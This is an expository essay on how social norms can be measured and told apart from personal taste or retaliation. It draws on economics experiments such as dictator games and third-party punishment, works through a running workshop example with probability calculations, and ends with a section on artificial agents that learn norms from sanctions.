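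If the newcomer asked the members whether music is inconsiderate, their answers would likewise reveal only their personal normative beliefs. To learn their normative expectations, the newcomer has to ask each of them what the others think. The simplest way is to ask, in an unpaid survey, how most people would rate an act. But guessing other people's opinions takes more effort than stating one's own, and Görges and Nosenzo warn that unpaid respondents may not bother.

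### Predicting what others said

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, introduced a method that pays people for guessing correctly. They used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with another player who has no say. According to Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, the method has two steps:

1. Participants read about the game and answer yes or no to whether the dictator should split the money approximately equally. They earn nothing for this answer.
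2. They guess how many of the others answered yes, and earn money if the guess matches the actual number.

A person's own view of what people should do is a personal normative belief, and their belief about what others think people should do is a normative expectation. Researchers can measure empirical expectations similarly, by asking people to guess what most others did and paying them for accuracy.

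In a workshop with 20 members, the newcomer could ask each member whether members ought to keep their radios off while others are working, and then how many of the other 19 said yes. Suppose only 6 members say yes, but the average guess is 16. This is pluralistic ignorance, because most members reject the rule but think most of the others accept it, and a list of reprimands could not have revealed it. Paying members for accurate guesses about how many others actually keep quiet would be harder, because nobody knows the true number if some members play music when they are alone.

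A yes-or-no question about a single act gives only coarse information, and its wording matters. Charness and colleagues note that researchers have variously asked what is "fair", what people "should do" and what is "appropriate", and that each word may bring a different standard to mind. The method can also produce false positives, in which people report a shared expectation where no norm exists. If the newcomer asked whether clamps should hang to the left or the right of the saws, members might correctly guess which side most would choose, even though nobody thinks members owe it to one another to hang them there.

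A newer variant lets people express doubt. Each person spreads 10 points over the possible answers according to how likely she thinks each one is. In the version that Charness and colleagues describe, she then earns, in dollars:

payment = 0.5 + p − 0.5 × Σ p_k²

Here p is the share of her points that she put on the correct answer, and the sum adds the squares of her shares for all the answers. Suppose a member is 70% sure that a colleague, whom the newcomer will pick at random, has said that radios ought to stay off. If she puts 7 points on "off" and 3 on "on", she earns 91 cents if she is right and 51 cents if she is wrong, which averages 79 cents. If she puts all 10 points on "off", she earns a dollar or nothing, which averages 70 cents. Reporting her real doubt is the better choice, at least if she cares only about her average earnings.

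### Matching other people's ratings

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, paid people to match others' ratings of an action rather than to give their own opinion. They had 199 people read about a choice and rate every available action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate. The experimenter then picked one action at random, and anyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session earned an extra 5 dollars in Pittsburgh or 10 in Michigan.

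Participants could have earned the money by agreeing on any rating, so they needed a way to guess which one the others would choose. The economist Thomas Schelling called an answer that stands out in such situations a focal point. Krupka and Weber assumed that if people share a norm, it will be the focal point. They left out a neutral rating because it might have stood out for reasons unrelated to norms.

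They applied the method to two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with 10 dollars and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both players start with 5 dollars and the dictator can either give or take. The possible final divisions are the same, but participants, who each saw only one version, rated some of them differently. On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), the average ratings included:

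| Dictator ends with | Other player ends with | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 | $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 | $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

To predict what dictators will do, Krupka and Weber put the ratings into a utility function:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ × N(a)

For each action a, π(a) is the dictator's money, V is how much he values it, N(a) is the average rating, and γ is how much he cares about acting appropriately. Suppose each dollar is worth 1 to him and γ is 2.9. In the standard version, keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.9 × 0.80 = 7.68 to him and an equal split is worth 5 + 2.9 × 0.87 = 7.52, so he keeps everything. In the bully version, keeping everything is worth 7.39 and an equal split is worth 7.70, so he splits the money equally. Only the ratings differ between the two versions, while his preferences and the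 payoffs are the same.

When other people played the two versions, their behaviour differed in line with the ratings. Krupka and Weber estimate that people will give up roughly 5 dollars to do something socially appropriate instead of something inappropriate. The raters did not make these choices themselves, so they were not rating the actions to justify their own behaviour. But a dictator may personally dislike taking money from someone, whatever others think of it. If most people share that dislike, the ratings and the choices could change together between the two versions without any norm causing the choices.

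### Whether the answers are reliable

Nobody can check the first answer in Bicchieri and Xiao's method, so people may say whatever makes them look good. If others expect them to do this, the second answer becomes misleading too. Suppose members of the workshop think the regulars will see their answers, so they say they want quiet. A member who correctly predicts this will earn the money, but her guess will describe what people pretend to want.

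Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022), in *Measuring Norms*, tried to produce this bias by varying whether outside monitors threatened to sanction respondents, which gave some people a reason to misreport what they thought a dictator should do. The effect was fairly small and not statistically significant. Their exploratory results suggest that the bias is more likely when people know about the incentives to misreport. Members who enforce a rule only to look sincere know these incentives well, so the newcomer should collect the answers anonymously. Asking some members for their opinions and others for the guesses would also help, because people who have just misreported their own opinions may be quicker to suspect that everyone else did.

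People also tend to think that others agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A member who hates music may guess that 15 of the others want quiet simply because she does. Paying for accurate guesses gives her a reason to think harder, but experimenters have mostly found similar answers with and without payment. Charness and colleagues cite a study by Fallucchi and colleagues (2025) in which payment helped somewhat when people had a selfish motive to answer inaccurately.

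In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) tested for this kind of bias in the matching game by comparing ratings from dictators, recipients and third parties with nothing at stake. The three groups gave similar ratings, although the dictators would have benefited from a norm that let them keep more. This is some evidence against selfish distortion, but the comparison could not detect the effect of a belief that all three groups held.

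The matching game has its own weakness, because participants can earn the money by agreeing on any rating, whether or not it reflects a norm. Fallucchi and Nosenzo tested this by attaching smiley faces to the rating scale, some of them conspicuously large. Görges and Nosenzo report that the faces made little difference where a clear norm existed, but that people picked the conspicuous rating more often where it did not. A second study did not reproduce the distortion, according to Charness and colleagues. The newcomer still has reason to be careful, because they don't yet know whether the workshop has a clear norm. If the workshop had an old notice about noise on the door, members might all rate music as inappropriate because they expected everyone else to remember the notice.

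It is also unclear whether the matching game measures normative expectations. To match the others' ratings, a participant has to predict what they will write down, while they are trying to predict everyone else's ratings too. Two members could both rate music as very inappropriate because each thinks the other believes there is an official view, even though neither attributes that view to anyone in particular. Görges and Nosenzo therefore prefer the two-step method when researchers are unsure whether a clear norm exists. Lane and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods directly and found that they gave consistent results.

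An average can also hide a disagreement. In experiments in rural Kenya by Fromell and colleagues (2019), which Görges and Nosenzo describe, people on average considered it appropriate to share most of one's wealth with other villagers. But when the researchers grouped similar answers, they found that some people held nearly the opposite view, that it was appropriate to accumulate wealth. The people who supported sharing were older and poorer. If the regulars in the workshop expected quiet and the evening class did not, the average answer would describe neither group.

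### Why correct expectations do not establish a norm

Suppose the newcomer avoids all these problems and gets honest, accurate answers. Every member keeps quiet, expects the others to do the same, and correctly believes that the others think people ought to keep quiet. The workshop then counts as having a norm of quiet by either method.

But all the members may simply hate noise. Each of them would keep the radio off and complain about other people's radios even if she thought nobody agreed with her. Her expectations are correct but don't influence what she does. The members lack the conditional preference, which neither method measures. Görges and Nosenzo likewise write that measuring norms is necessary but not sufficient to show that they affect behaviour. Researchers would also need to observe a change in the norms that came from outside.

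The answers are still useful, especially when they are negative. The newcomer who gave the norm a probability of 50%, taste 30% and retaliation 20% may find that the members do not expect quiet of one another. A norm then cannot explain their reprimands, and the probabilities become 60% for taste and 40% for retaliation. If the members do expect quiet, the newcomer learns much less, because members who act on taste or retaliation may expect it too. If they would do so in six workshops out of ten, the probability of the norm rises only from 50% to 62.5%.

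Researchers can learn more from the answers by combining them with choices. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008) combined Dutch proposers' expectations with their offers in the ultimatum game to estimate how much people minded inequality. People minded being behind more as the gap grew, but each further increase added less. Young and highly educated people minded inequality less than others did. The model that used proposers' stated expectations performed better than one that assumed correct expectations, including on new choices.

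However, the proposers' expectations were about what responders would do, not what people thought a proposer ought to do. The estimates show how much the participants disliked inequality, but someone may dislike it as a matter of taste or because she believes her society condemns it.

The newcomer might make a similar comparison by checking whether the members who expect quiet are also the ones who complain. The false consensus effect makes this unreliable. Suppose half the members dislike music and complain 73% of the time, the rest complain 5% of the time, and expectations don't affect whether anyone complains. Suppose also that 80% of those who dislike music believe the others want quiet, compared with 30% of the rest. The members who expect quiet will then complain about 54% of the time and the others about 20%. The newcomer might attribute this large difference to a norm, even though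 taste alone produced it.

### Changing what people expect

This problem disappears if someone other than the members decides who holds which expectation. Bicchieri and Xiao did this with the dictator game. They led dictators to expect either more selfishness or more fairness from other dictators, then observed how the dictators divided the money. In some cases the two expectations conflicted. A dictator might believe that most others kept the money but thought one ought to share it.

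Bicchieri and Xiao report that when the expectations conflicted, dictators' beliefs about what others did significantly predicted their own choices. Their beliefs about what others thought one ought to do had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for their beliefs about what others did. A fixed taste for fairness does not explain this, because someone with such a taste would share the same amount whatever she believed about other dictators.

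The result fits Bicchieri's definition well when dictators expect others to endorse fairness but act selfishly. These dictators lack one of the two expectations the definition requires, that others will act fairly, so the norm should no longer influence them. But the definition also requires normative expectations. A dictator who shares because others do, but believes they see no obligation to share, is following a descriptive norm at most. An experiment in which only beliefs about behaviour make a difference therefore shows that people's choices are conditional, but not that a social norm makes them so.

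A study in Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn and colleagues (2020), which Görges and Nosenzo describe, changed normative expectations instead. Women there typically needed permission from a male guardian, usually a father or husband, to work outside the home. Nearly 90% of the young husbands in the study thought it appropriate for women to work outside the home, but a large majority underestimated how many similar men agreed. The researchers corrected this belief for a randomly chosen group. These husbands became more willing to help their wives look for work, and four months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

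Because researchers chose at random which husbands received the correction, differences in the husbands' existing tastes cannot easily explain the result. But the correction may have changed those tastes. A husband who learned that most men approved could have concluded that they knew something he did not, such as that these jobs were respectable, and then acted on his own new opinion. Researchers can check for this by asking people for their own views again after the correction.

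Behaviour does not always change when expectations do. *The Importance of Peers for Compliance with Norms of Fair Sharing* reports that, in a dictator game with 850 people, peers strongly influenced what participants perceived the norm to be. But it found only limited evidence that either the norm or the peers affected how much participants shared. This could mean that participants did not care much about the norm, or that those who did care would have followed it whatever their peers did.

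Theorists disagree about whether people follow norms conditionally. Görges and Nosenzo note that Bicchieri assumes they do, while Kimbrough and Vostroknutov assume they do not. If some people keep to their group's rule whether or not anyone else still does, researchers who change those people's expectations in an experiment will classify them as acting on personal preferences. Wang (2022), in *Normative expectations and subjective beliefs*, argues that Bicchieri's experiments have limitations and proposes a more rigorous design, with a separate hypothesis for each kind of condition in Bicchieri's definition.

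### The same test in the workshop

Suppose the newcomer persuades the members to fill in an anonymous questionnaire. Most of them turn out to play music when they are alone in the building, and hardly any think people ought to keep quiet. The newcomer pins the results to the wall, and the members believe them.

In the workshop model, E is now 0 for everyone, so the rate of reprimands for music falls from 73% to 5% if members were enforcing a norm, but stays at 73% if they were acting on taste or retaliation.

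A few observations are now enough to distinguish a norm from taste or retaliation. A piece of music is about 3.5 times as likely to pass without a reprimand if members had been enforcing a norm (0.95/0.27). Three such pieces in a row favour the norm by about 44 to 1, which would raise a newcomer's confidence in that explanation from 50% to 98%. A single reprimand would favour taste or retaliation by about 15 to 1.

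The size of the fall also helps distinguish a group whose members each have mixed motives from one whose members have different motives. If every member has a weight of 2 on the norm and 1 each on taste and retaliation, V drops from 1 to −1 and the rate of reprimands falls to 27%. If half the members act only on the norm and half only on taste, the overall rate falls to 39%, and the names in the record will show that the same people are still complaining.

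The newcomer should also ask the members again what they expect, because some may not believe the results. If all the members had been enforcing a norm but only 60% of them believed the notice, the rate would fall to about 32%. Without a second questionnaire, this drop would look much like one caused by a mixture of motives.

A more serious difficulty is that the notice may change the cost of speaking up. A member who simply hates music used to think the others would take her side. Now she knows they won't, and complaining may feel much more awkward. If her cost rises from 3 to 7, her V falls to 4 − 7 = −3, and she will complain only 5% of the time, just as often as a member who has stopped enforcing a norm. The newcomer could reduce this problem by letting people object in a way that is equally easy before and after the notice, such as dropping an unsigned note in a box. Experimenters can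 control the cost more easily by fixing the price of punishment and keeping the punisher anonymous.

### Evidence about sanctioning itself

Most of these experiments are about how people share money. Only a few are relevant to how people's expectations affect their willingness to sanction others, so the workshop model's prediction for the norm is based on little evidence.

The experiments by Li and colleagues varied what participants believed about other people's behaviour, but not what they thought others approved of.

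In *Behaving as Expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) varied normative expectations in a modified ultimatum game, where a responder can sanction a proposer by rejecting his offer. When they changed what players knew about the offers available to the proposer, the players' behaviour and views of what was fair changed accordingly. Proposers and responders largely agreed on which choices people considered fair.

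However, retaliation could produce a similar pattern. A responder may see a low offer as unkind if she knows the proposer could have made a better one, and as less unkind if he had no better option. She would then reject it more often in the first case, even if she never thought about what other people consider fair. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change what responders believe about other people's opinions without changing what they know about the proposer's options.

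Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured norms for punishment without manipulating people's beliefs about them. Online, participants rated the possible actions in four games, once according to their own opinion and once according to society's. One game let an uninvolved person punish someone else. About four weeks later, the same people played all four games in a laboratory.

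Participants' own opinions predicted their behaviour in every game, even when the analysis controlled for money and their ratings of society's opinion. In a second version, where other people could scrutinise the decisions, participants gave significantly more weight to society's opinion in two of the four games and in all four combined, while the weight they gave to their own opinion hardly changed. The two kinds of rating were correlated, so a researcher who asked only about society's opinion could wrongly attribute punishments to a social norm when they came from the punishers' own convictions.

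## How bystanders react to the act and to the punisher

A bystander, or third party, is someone who learns of an act or a sanction but neither carried it out nor was its target. When a member of the workshop plays music and another tells him to stop, bystanders can react to either of them. If they object to the music even though it does not disturb their own work, this suggests they have some reason other than harm to themselves. They may back the member who complained, join in, ignore her or tell her to leave the man alone. Those reactions show what the group thinks of people who enforce the rule, which can differ from what it thinks of the rule.

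### Punishment by people who were not harmed

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, added an onlooker to the dictator game. Sixty-six students in Zurich played once, anonymously, in groups of three. The dictator had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a recipient who had none. The onlooker had 50 points and could spend them to punish the dictator, who lost 3 points for each point she spent. She stated in advance how many points she would spend for each amount he might give.

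About 60% of the 22 onlookers punished the dictator at each transfer below 50. They spent an average of 14 points punishing a dictator who gave nothing, which reduced his earnings by 42 points, and almost nothing punishing one who gave half. Dictators still earned slightly more by giving less, because they lost only 8.4 points to punishment for every 10 they withheld.

The dictator's choice did not change the onlooker's earnings, so she had no personal loss to avenge. In the Zurich experiment by Falk and colleagues, every defection harmed all the other players, so anger at a personal loss could explain the punishment. Fehr and Fischbacher argue that sanctions by an injured person may have nothing to do with standards of behaviour, while sanctions by third parties reveal those standards. Their design does not establish the second claim, because an onlooker may punish according to a view of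 fairness that is only her own.

A second experiment used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player could keep 10 points or send them to the other, who then received 30. Of the 24 onlookers, 45.8% punished a player who kept his points when his partner had sent hers, but only 20.8% punished him when both had kept them. Keeping the points deprived the partner of 30 in either case, so the harm alone cannot explain the difference. Fehr and Fischbacher suggest a norm of conditional cooperation, under which keeping the points is worse when the partner has sent hers.

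People still punished much more when they had been harmed themselves. In two further experiments, people could punish either the player who had affected their own earnings or a player from another group. For every 10 points that a dictator fell short of an even split, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishing him and outsiders about 2.1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, victims spent an average of 8.4 points on punishing a defector, and outsiders spent 3.1 on punishing one whose partner had cooperated. Even where bystanders punish because of a norm, retaliation may account for much of the punishment by victims.

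### Envy and the design of the experiment

Onlookers may have punished a dictator who gave nothing because he was richer, since he kept 100 points, twice as many as the onlooker had. Envy could also explain why they punished a lone defector more than two players who both defected. The lone defector had 55 points and the onlooker 40, whereas two defectors had only 25 each. But envy does not explain why 5 of the 24 onlookers punished mutual defectors, who were poorer than they were. This is weak evidence against envy, because those 5 spent little and 2 of the 24 also punished a player who had cooperated with a defector.

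Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, raise several objections to the standard game. Onlookers can only punish or do nothing, so every mistake counts as punishment. They also have an audience, because the victim learns what they did. Because onlookers respond to a list of possible transfers, they may guess that the researchers want their answers to vary with the dictator's selfishness. They may also overestimate how angry they would be. Researchers who ask about anger without measuring envy may confuse the two.

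Their own experiment removed these features. They told 315 students in Miami that each was playing with two other people, but a computer program made the others' decisions. Each player started with 5 dollars. The student was either the recipient or a witness, and the dictator either took 4 dollars from the recipient or took nothing. In the next round, everyone had another 5 dollars, and the student could give money to the dictator, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar she removed from him. Nobody else could watch.

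Of the 65 students who witnessed the unfair treatment, 11 paid to punish and only 2 removed at least 4 dollars, the amount needed to wipe out the dictator's gain. Of the 61 victims, 21 punished and 13 removed at least 4 dollars. When the analysis separated envy from anger, unfairness made witnesses more envious but no angrier. Another 45 witnesses, who started with 9 dollars, felt less envy, and their punishment was not statistically significant either.

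Pedersen and colleagues then asked other people to imagine being in the game. In an online sample, 16% of those who imagined being witnesses said they would remove at least 4 dollars, compared with the 3% who did so in the real game. Among students from the same university as the original participants, the figure was 6%, so people's poor predictions may explain less of the earlier results than the online sample suggests. Pedersen and colleagues also acknowledge that they changed several features at once and cannot tell which mattered.

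Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015) later tested two of these features directly in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, varying how much money third parties started with and whether they had to decide in advance. An earlier title of the paper states its conclusion that anger motivates third-party punishment and that neither envy nor advance decisions explain it. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, found that people did not reliably punish a player who created inequality without imposing costs on anyone. His participants were playing with the person they could punish, so the result is better evidence about envy than about bystanders.

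Envy is also less plausible in the workshop than in these games, since turning on a radio does not make anyone richer. Deterrence is another selfish motive, and it fits the workshop better. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) propose that people punish on behalf of others because their minds are adapted to deter threats to their own interests. A member whom the music does not disturb may still object because she expects to work next to the radio later.

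The newcomer should therefore check whether a bystander is uninvolved. In an experiment in *Self-serving reward and punishment* (Chen, Lian and Zheng, 2023), third parties had interests that either matched or conflicted with those of the person they were judging. Their rewards and punishments departed from the levels that society considered legitimate. A bystander may say too little because they are friends with the man with the radio, or too much because they want his bench.

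### Punishing to look trustworthy

A bystander with no stake in the act may still care what other people think of her. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models someone who can punish a selfish act before another person decides whether to accept her as a partner. The person choosing cannot see whether the potential partner is trustworthy or exploitative. Trustworthy people more often lose little on balance by punishing, because they have more to gain from deterring harm to others (the victim may reward them, for example) and tend to have more partners who can protect them from retaliation.

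Punishment can work as a signal in the model if two conditions hold:

- P(cheap | trustworthy) / P(cheap | exploitative) > c/b
- P(expensive | exploitative) / P(expensive | trustworthy) > b/c

Here b is the probability that a person is trustworthy times the gain from accepting a trustworthy partner, and c is the probability that she is exploitative times the loss from accepting an exploitative one. The conditions ensure that it is better to accept people who punish and to refuse people who do not.

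Suppose half the population is trustworthy, a good partner is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −2, so b is 0.5 and c is 1. Punishing requires little sacrifice from trustworthy people 40% of the time and from exploitative people 10% of the time. The two ratios are then 4 and 1.5, which exceed the required 2 and 0.5. If people punish whenever it requires little sacrifice, someone who punishes has an 80% chance of being trustworthy, and accepting her is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. Someone who does not punish has a 40% chance of being trustworthy, and accepting her is worth −0.8 on average.

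Punishing can stop being useful as a signal of trustworthiness when people have a better one. Suppose people can also help a stranger, which is easy for trustworthy people 80% of the time and for exploitative people 10% of the time, regardless of how hard they find it to punish. Someone who punishes but does not help then has about a 47% chance of being trustworthy, and accepting her has an expected payoff of −0.59. She gains nothing by punishing, so the model predicts that people will punish less when they can show their character by helping.

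An online experiment supported this prediction. One participant could punish a selfish player, and a second, who knew what the first had done, then decided how much money to entrust to the first. In 397 pairs where helping was not an option, punishers were entrusted with 16 percentage points more of the second participant's money than non-punishers were, and they returned 8 points more. When participants could also help, the share who punished fell from 41% to 30%. Punishers were then entrusted with only 4 points more than non-punishers and were no more trustworthy, while helpers were entrusted with 37 points more than people who did not help.

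The fall from 41% to 30% suggests that some people punish to make a good impression. The 30% who still punished could gain little trust by doing so, so many of them probably had another reason, unless they overestimated how much others would admire them.

Someone who punishes to look trustworthy expects bystanders to think better of her for it. She would have little reason to reprimand a man for playing music if she thought everyone else enjoyed it. Her reprimand is therefore evidence of a normative expectation, even if she likes the music herself. But it shows only what she believes about the others, and under pluralistic ignorance that belief would be wrong.

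The punisher's audience may also be smaller than the group. She may want to impress the caretaker and not care what the members think. Some reputations don't depend on approval. Pedersen and colleagues mention that people may punish to show that they are dangerous to exploit, which can work even if the audience thinks they are in the wrong.

### What people think of those who sanction

Observers who approve of a punisher may still prefer another response. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) reports 24 studies with more than 21,000 participants. People saw third parties who compensated a victim as better partners than those who punished the offender, even when they were inclined to punish themselves. In the workshop, a bystander who offers the disturbed member a quieter bench may make a better impression than one who scolds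 the man with the radio, but her offer would not appear in a record of sanctions.

Metanorms can restrict how people enforce a rule as well as oblige them to enforce it. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, surveyed 22,863 people about them. One animation showed somebody depleting a shared resource, and four written scenarios described people behaving out of place, for example by singing in a library or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated how appropriate each act was, and how appropriate it would be to respond in various ways. On a scale from 0 to 5, the averages across countries were:

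| Response to the breach | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 |
| Making an angry remark to the person | 2.61 |
| Talking to somebody else about the person | 2.40 |
| Avoiding the person in future | 2.02 |

People rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response in 31 countries and an angry remark as the most appropriate in the other 26. Physical confrontation had an average rating of only 1.80, though that figure comes from different scenarios. Everywhere, the worse people considered the act, the more appropriate they thought an angry remark was and the less appropriate they thought it was to do nothing. A bystander who ignores a minor breach may therefore be doing what her group thinks she should.

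People in different countries also preferred different sanctions. Where people considered gossip more appropriate, they tended to consider physical confrontation and avoidance less appropriate. Gossip was more acceptable in richer countries, and physical confrontation was more acceptable in poorer ones. In a workshop where members prefer to complain behind the offender's back, a newcomer who writes down only the reprimands they hear could miss most of the enforcement.

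These ratings measure participants' personal normative beliefs about sanctioning, not their normative expectations. Most participants were students in cities, and the scenarios were hypothetical. The ratings seem somewhat related to behaviour, because in countries where participants rated a sanction as more appropriate, they also reported using it more often (correlations between 0.40 and 0.60).

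Bystanders' reactions can also depend on who imposes the sanction. *Why we don't always punish* reports an experiment in which people preferred to partner with a third party who punished rather than a victim who did. They also preferred victims who held back to victims who punished. This fits the earlier finding that people retaliate more often when their punisher is also their victim. Bystanders may accept a complaint about a radio from an uninvolved member, but suspect the member at the next bench of taking revenge.

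Some groups punish people who fail to enforce a rule. Kamei, Sharma and Walker compared students in the United Kingdom and India who could punish defectors as third parties and then punish one another for their punishment decisions. In the United Kingdom, students strongly punished third parties who did not punish defectors or who punished cooperators. In India, students punished less overall, and their punishment of one another followed this pattern less closely.

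The newcomer therefore has to interpret a sanction against a punisher carefully. Suppose a member shouts at the man with the radio and a bystander tells her to calm down. In the sanction record, the member appears to have broken a rule about shouting or interfering. The bystander may think the music is fine, or she may agree that people should keep quiet but think that the member was too harsh or that it was not the member's place to speak. If the bystander objects to the shouting but would have supported a quiet word, the rule about music may still hold.

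### Two tests in the workshop

Suppose a member sees through a window that a man has turned on a radio at the benches, but she cannot hear it. The music does not disturb her work, so H is 0 in the workshop model. As before, she reprimands him 73% of the time if she enforces a norm and 5% of the time if she only retaliates for harm to herself.

If she acts on personal taste, how often she reprimands him depends on what she dislikes. If she hates the sound of music, a radio she cannot hear should not bother her, and she again reprimands him 5% of the time. But her taste may be about how others behave. If she dislikes other people playing music around those who are working, whether or not she hears it, she reprimands him 73% of the time.

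Each reprimand from a member out of earshot is therefore about 15 times as likely under a norm, or under a taste about other people's conduct, as under retaliation (0.73/0.05). Suppose the newcomer initially gives the norm a probability of 50%, the taste 30% and retaliation 20%. After one such reprimand, these become about 61%, 37% and 2%. Further reprimands would make retaliation even less likely, but the ratio of the norm's probability to the taste's would stay at 5 to 3.

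The newcomer can separate those two by changing what members expect, as with the notice about the questionnaire. The two tests together give each explanation a different pattern of reprimands:

| If members act on | A member out of earshot, while everyone still expects quiet | A member whose work the music disrupts, after everyone stops expecting quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm** | 73% | 5% |
| **A taste about other people's conduct** | 73% | 73% |
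| **Retaliation** | 5% | 73% |

A few observations can be enough. If members out of earshot object on three of four occasions before the notice goes up, and members at the benches object on none of four occasions afterwards, the probability that the group has a norm rises from 50% to more than 99%. The newcomer could also watch members who are out of earshot after the notice has gone up. The rate of objection would then stay at 73% only if members had a taste about other people's conduct.

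A member who merely hates the sound of music would produce the same figures as one who retaliates. To tell them apart, the newcomer would have to watch somebody who can hear the radio while doing a job it does not disrupt, such as sweeping. Mixed motives produce rates in between. For example, if every member gives the norm a weight of 2, and taste about conduct and retaliation a weight of 1 each, members out of earshot object half the time.

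### Shared tastes and silent bystanders

People tend to read a group's anger as a sign that somebody has broken a norm. *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* found that participants from Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States thought a breach most likely when the group looked angry, less likely when it looked sad and least likely when it looked neutral. But a group can also be angry because its members have the same personal preference about how others behave. In that case, more angry bystanders would show only that the preference was common.

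Bystanders' silence is also ambiguous. The witnesses in Pedersen and colleagues' study found the dictator's behaviour just as unfair and morally wrong as the victims did, but few paid to punish it. Bystanders in the workshop may disapprove of the music but stay silent to avoid trouble or retaliation. They may also think the people at the benches should speak for themselves, or they may be waiting for somebody else to object first.

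In the workshop model, the strength of a reprimand or a silence as evidence depends on the deterrent to speaking. At the usual deterrent of 3, a member out of earshot is about 3.5 times as likely to say nothing under retaliation as under a norm, so roughly two such silences cancel out one reprimand. If complaining about something that does not affect her feels more awkward and the deterrent rises to 5, she objects 27% of the time under a norm and 0.7% of the time under retaliation. A single reprimand then favours the norm by about 40 to 1, and about twelve silences cancel it out.

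## Artificial agents that learn norms from sanctions

Like any newcomer, a robot that starts work in a care home or a program that joins an online forum has to learn how the others want it to behave, often only by watching how they react to one another. Much of the research on such agents defines norms by sanctions, so it doesn't examine why people sanction.

### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

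Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) set out such a definition in detail in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They call behaviour normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. In their account, a sanction is any remark or action that conveys approval or disapproval, and it influences everyone who hears of it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns how people expect prime ministers to act, even though the prime minister never hears the criticism.

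"Conventional" means that people reproduce the pattern because of precedent. Leibo and colleagues model each person as if her brain contained a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. They define convention by how changing a person's memories would change her behavior. For example, a workshop member may remember others reprimanding people for music. If she reprimands people out of convention, replacing a fraction f of those memories with memories of others letting the music pass makes her less likely to reprimand people herself, and the effect grows with f.

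A convention is "generic" in scope if it holds in a large group of people who are mostly strangers to one another, unlike a family's way of celebrating birthdays.

Unlike Bicchieri's definition, this one does not mention preferences. Leibo and colleagues count that as an advantage. Modellers who explain norms by preferences have to choose the preferences themselves, and small changes in the values they choose can greatly change the results.

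The best argument for starting from sanctions is that they are public and a newcomer has to act on what people enforce. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, note that companies may have to keep their agents' goals secret for commercial or privacy reasons, and that humans cannot publish theirs. But human drivers and self-driving cars can both sanction a bad driver publicly by honking. A honk can also change how people drive whatever the reason for it, since a driver may take a mere warning as a rebuke and drive more carefully. Someone who only wants to stay out of trouble needs to know what provokes honking but does not need to know the motive.

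### What a record leaves open under this definition

Even someone who accepts the definition cannot identify a norm from a list of sanctions alone, because the pattern must be both generic and conventional.

More observations can help with scope. If people who barely know one another reprimand the same act on different days and in different rooms, the pattern probably does not belong to one circle of friends. (Taken strictly, a workshop of 20 regulars may be too small to have a generic convention at all. Bicchieri's definition could still count its rule of quiet as a social norm among the members.)

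It is harder to tell whether the pattern is conventional, because that depends on whether precedent sustains it. Suppose every member hates noise. They would still object to the music if all their memories of reprimands were replaced with memories of people ignoring it. Their reprimands are regular and widespread, but only because their tastes coincide. Members who retaliate for ruined work would also continue to do so. The newcomer would hear the same reprimands in all these workshops, so the record does not show whether the definition applies. The newcomer again lacks evidence of what people would do in other circumstances, in this case under different precedents rather than different expectations.

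Leibo and colleagues could reply that taste and convention are hard to separate. In their theory, people acquire tastes from experience and culture, so a member may hate noise because she spent years among people who condemned it. They also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state and recall, from implicit norms, which repetition has turned into habit. They argue that repetition can change an implicit norm but reflection cannot.

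If they are right, changing what members expect is a less reliable test than it seemed. A member who reads a notice on the wall saying that nobody expects quiet might keep reprimanding people for months, out of a habit she learned from the group. An observer who expected her to stop immediately would mistake that habit for a personal preference. The observer could wait longer, but the old list of reprimands does not show how long such a habit takes to fade.

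### Learning from violations and from compliance

Some early systems for identifying norms inferred them from signals of a violation, such as a sanction. This fails when agents mostly comply. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) addresses this problem by inferring norms from the plans that other agents seem to be carrying out.

Suppose the members of the workshop follow a rule of quiet. They play music on only 1 occasion in 200, and are reprimanded 73% of the time when they do. Over 100 occasions, the newcomer has a 69% chance of hearing no reprimand for music. A system that learned only from reprimands would usually have nothing to learn from, even though nearly everyone was following the rule.

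Compliance is also evidence of a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that inferred hidden constraints from the behaviour of experts who respect them. It also cites Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), whose agents use Bayesian rule induction to infer shared rules from other agents' behaviour and violations. Such a learner compares how probable its observations are with and without each possible rule.

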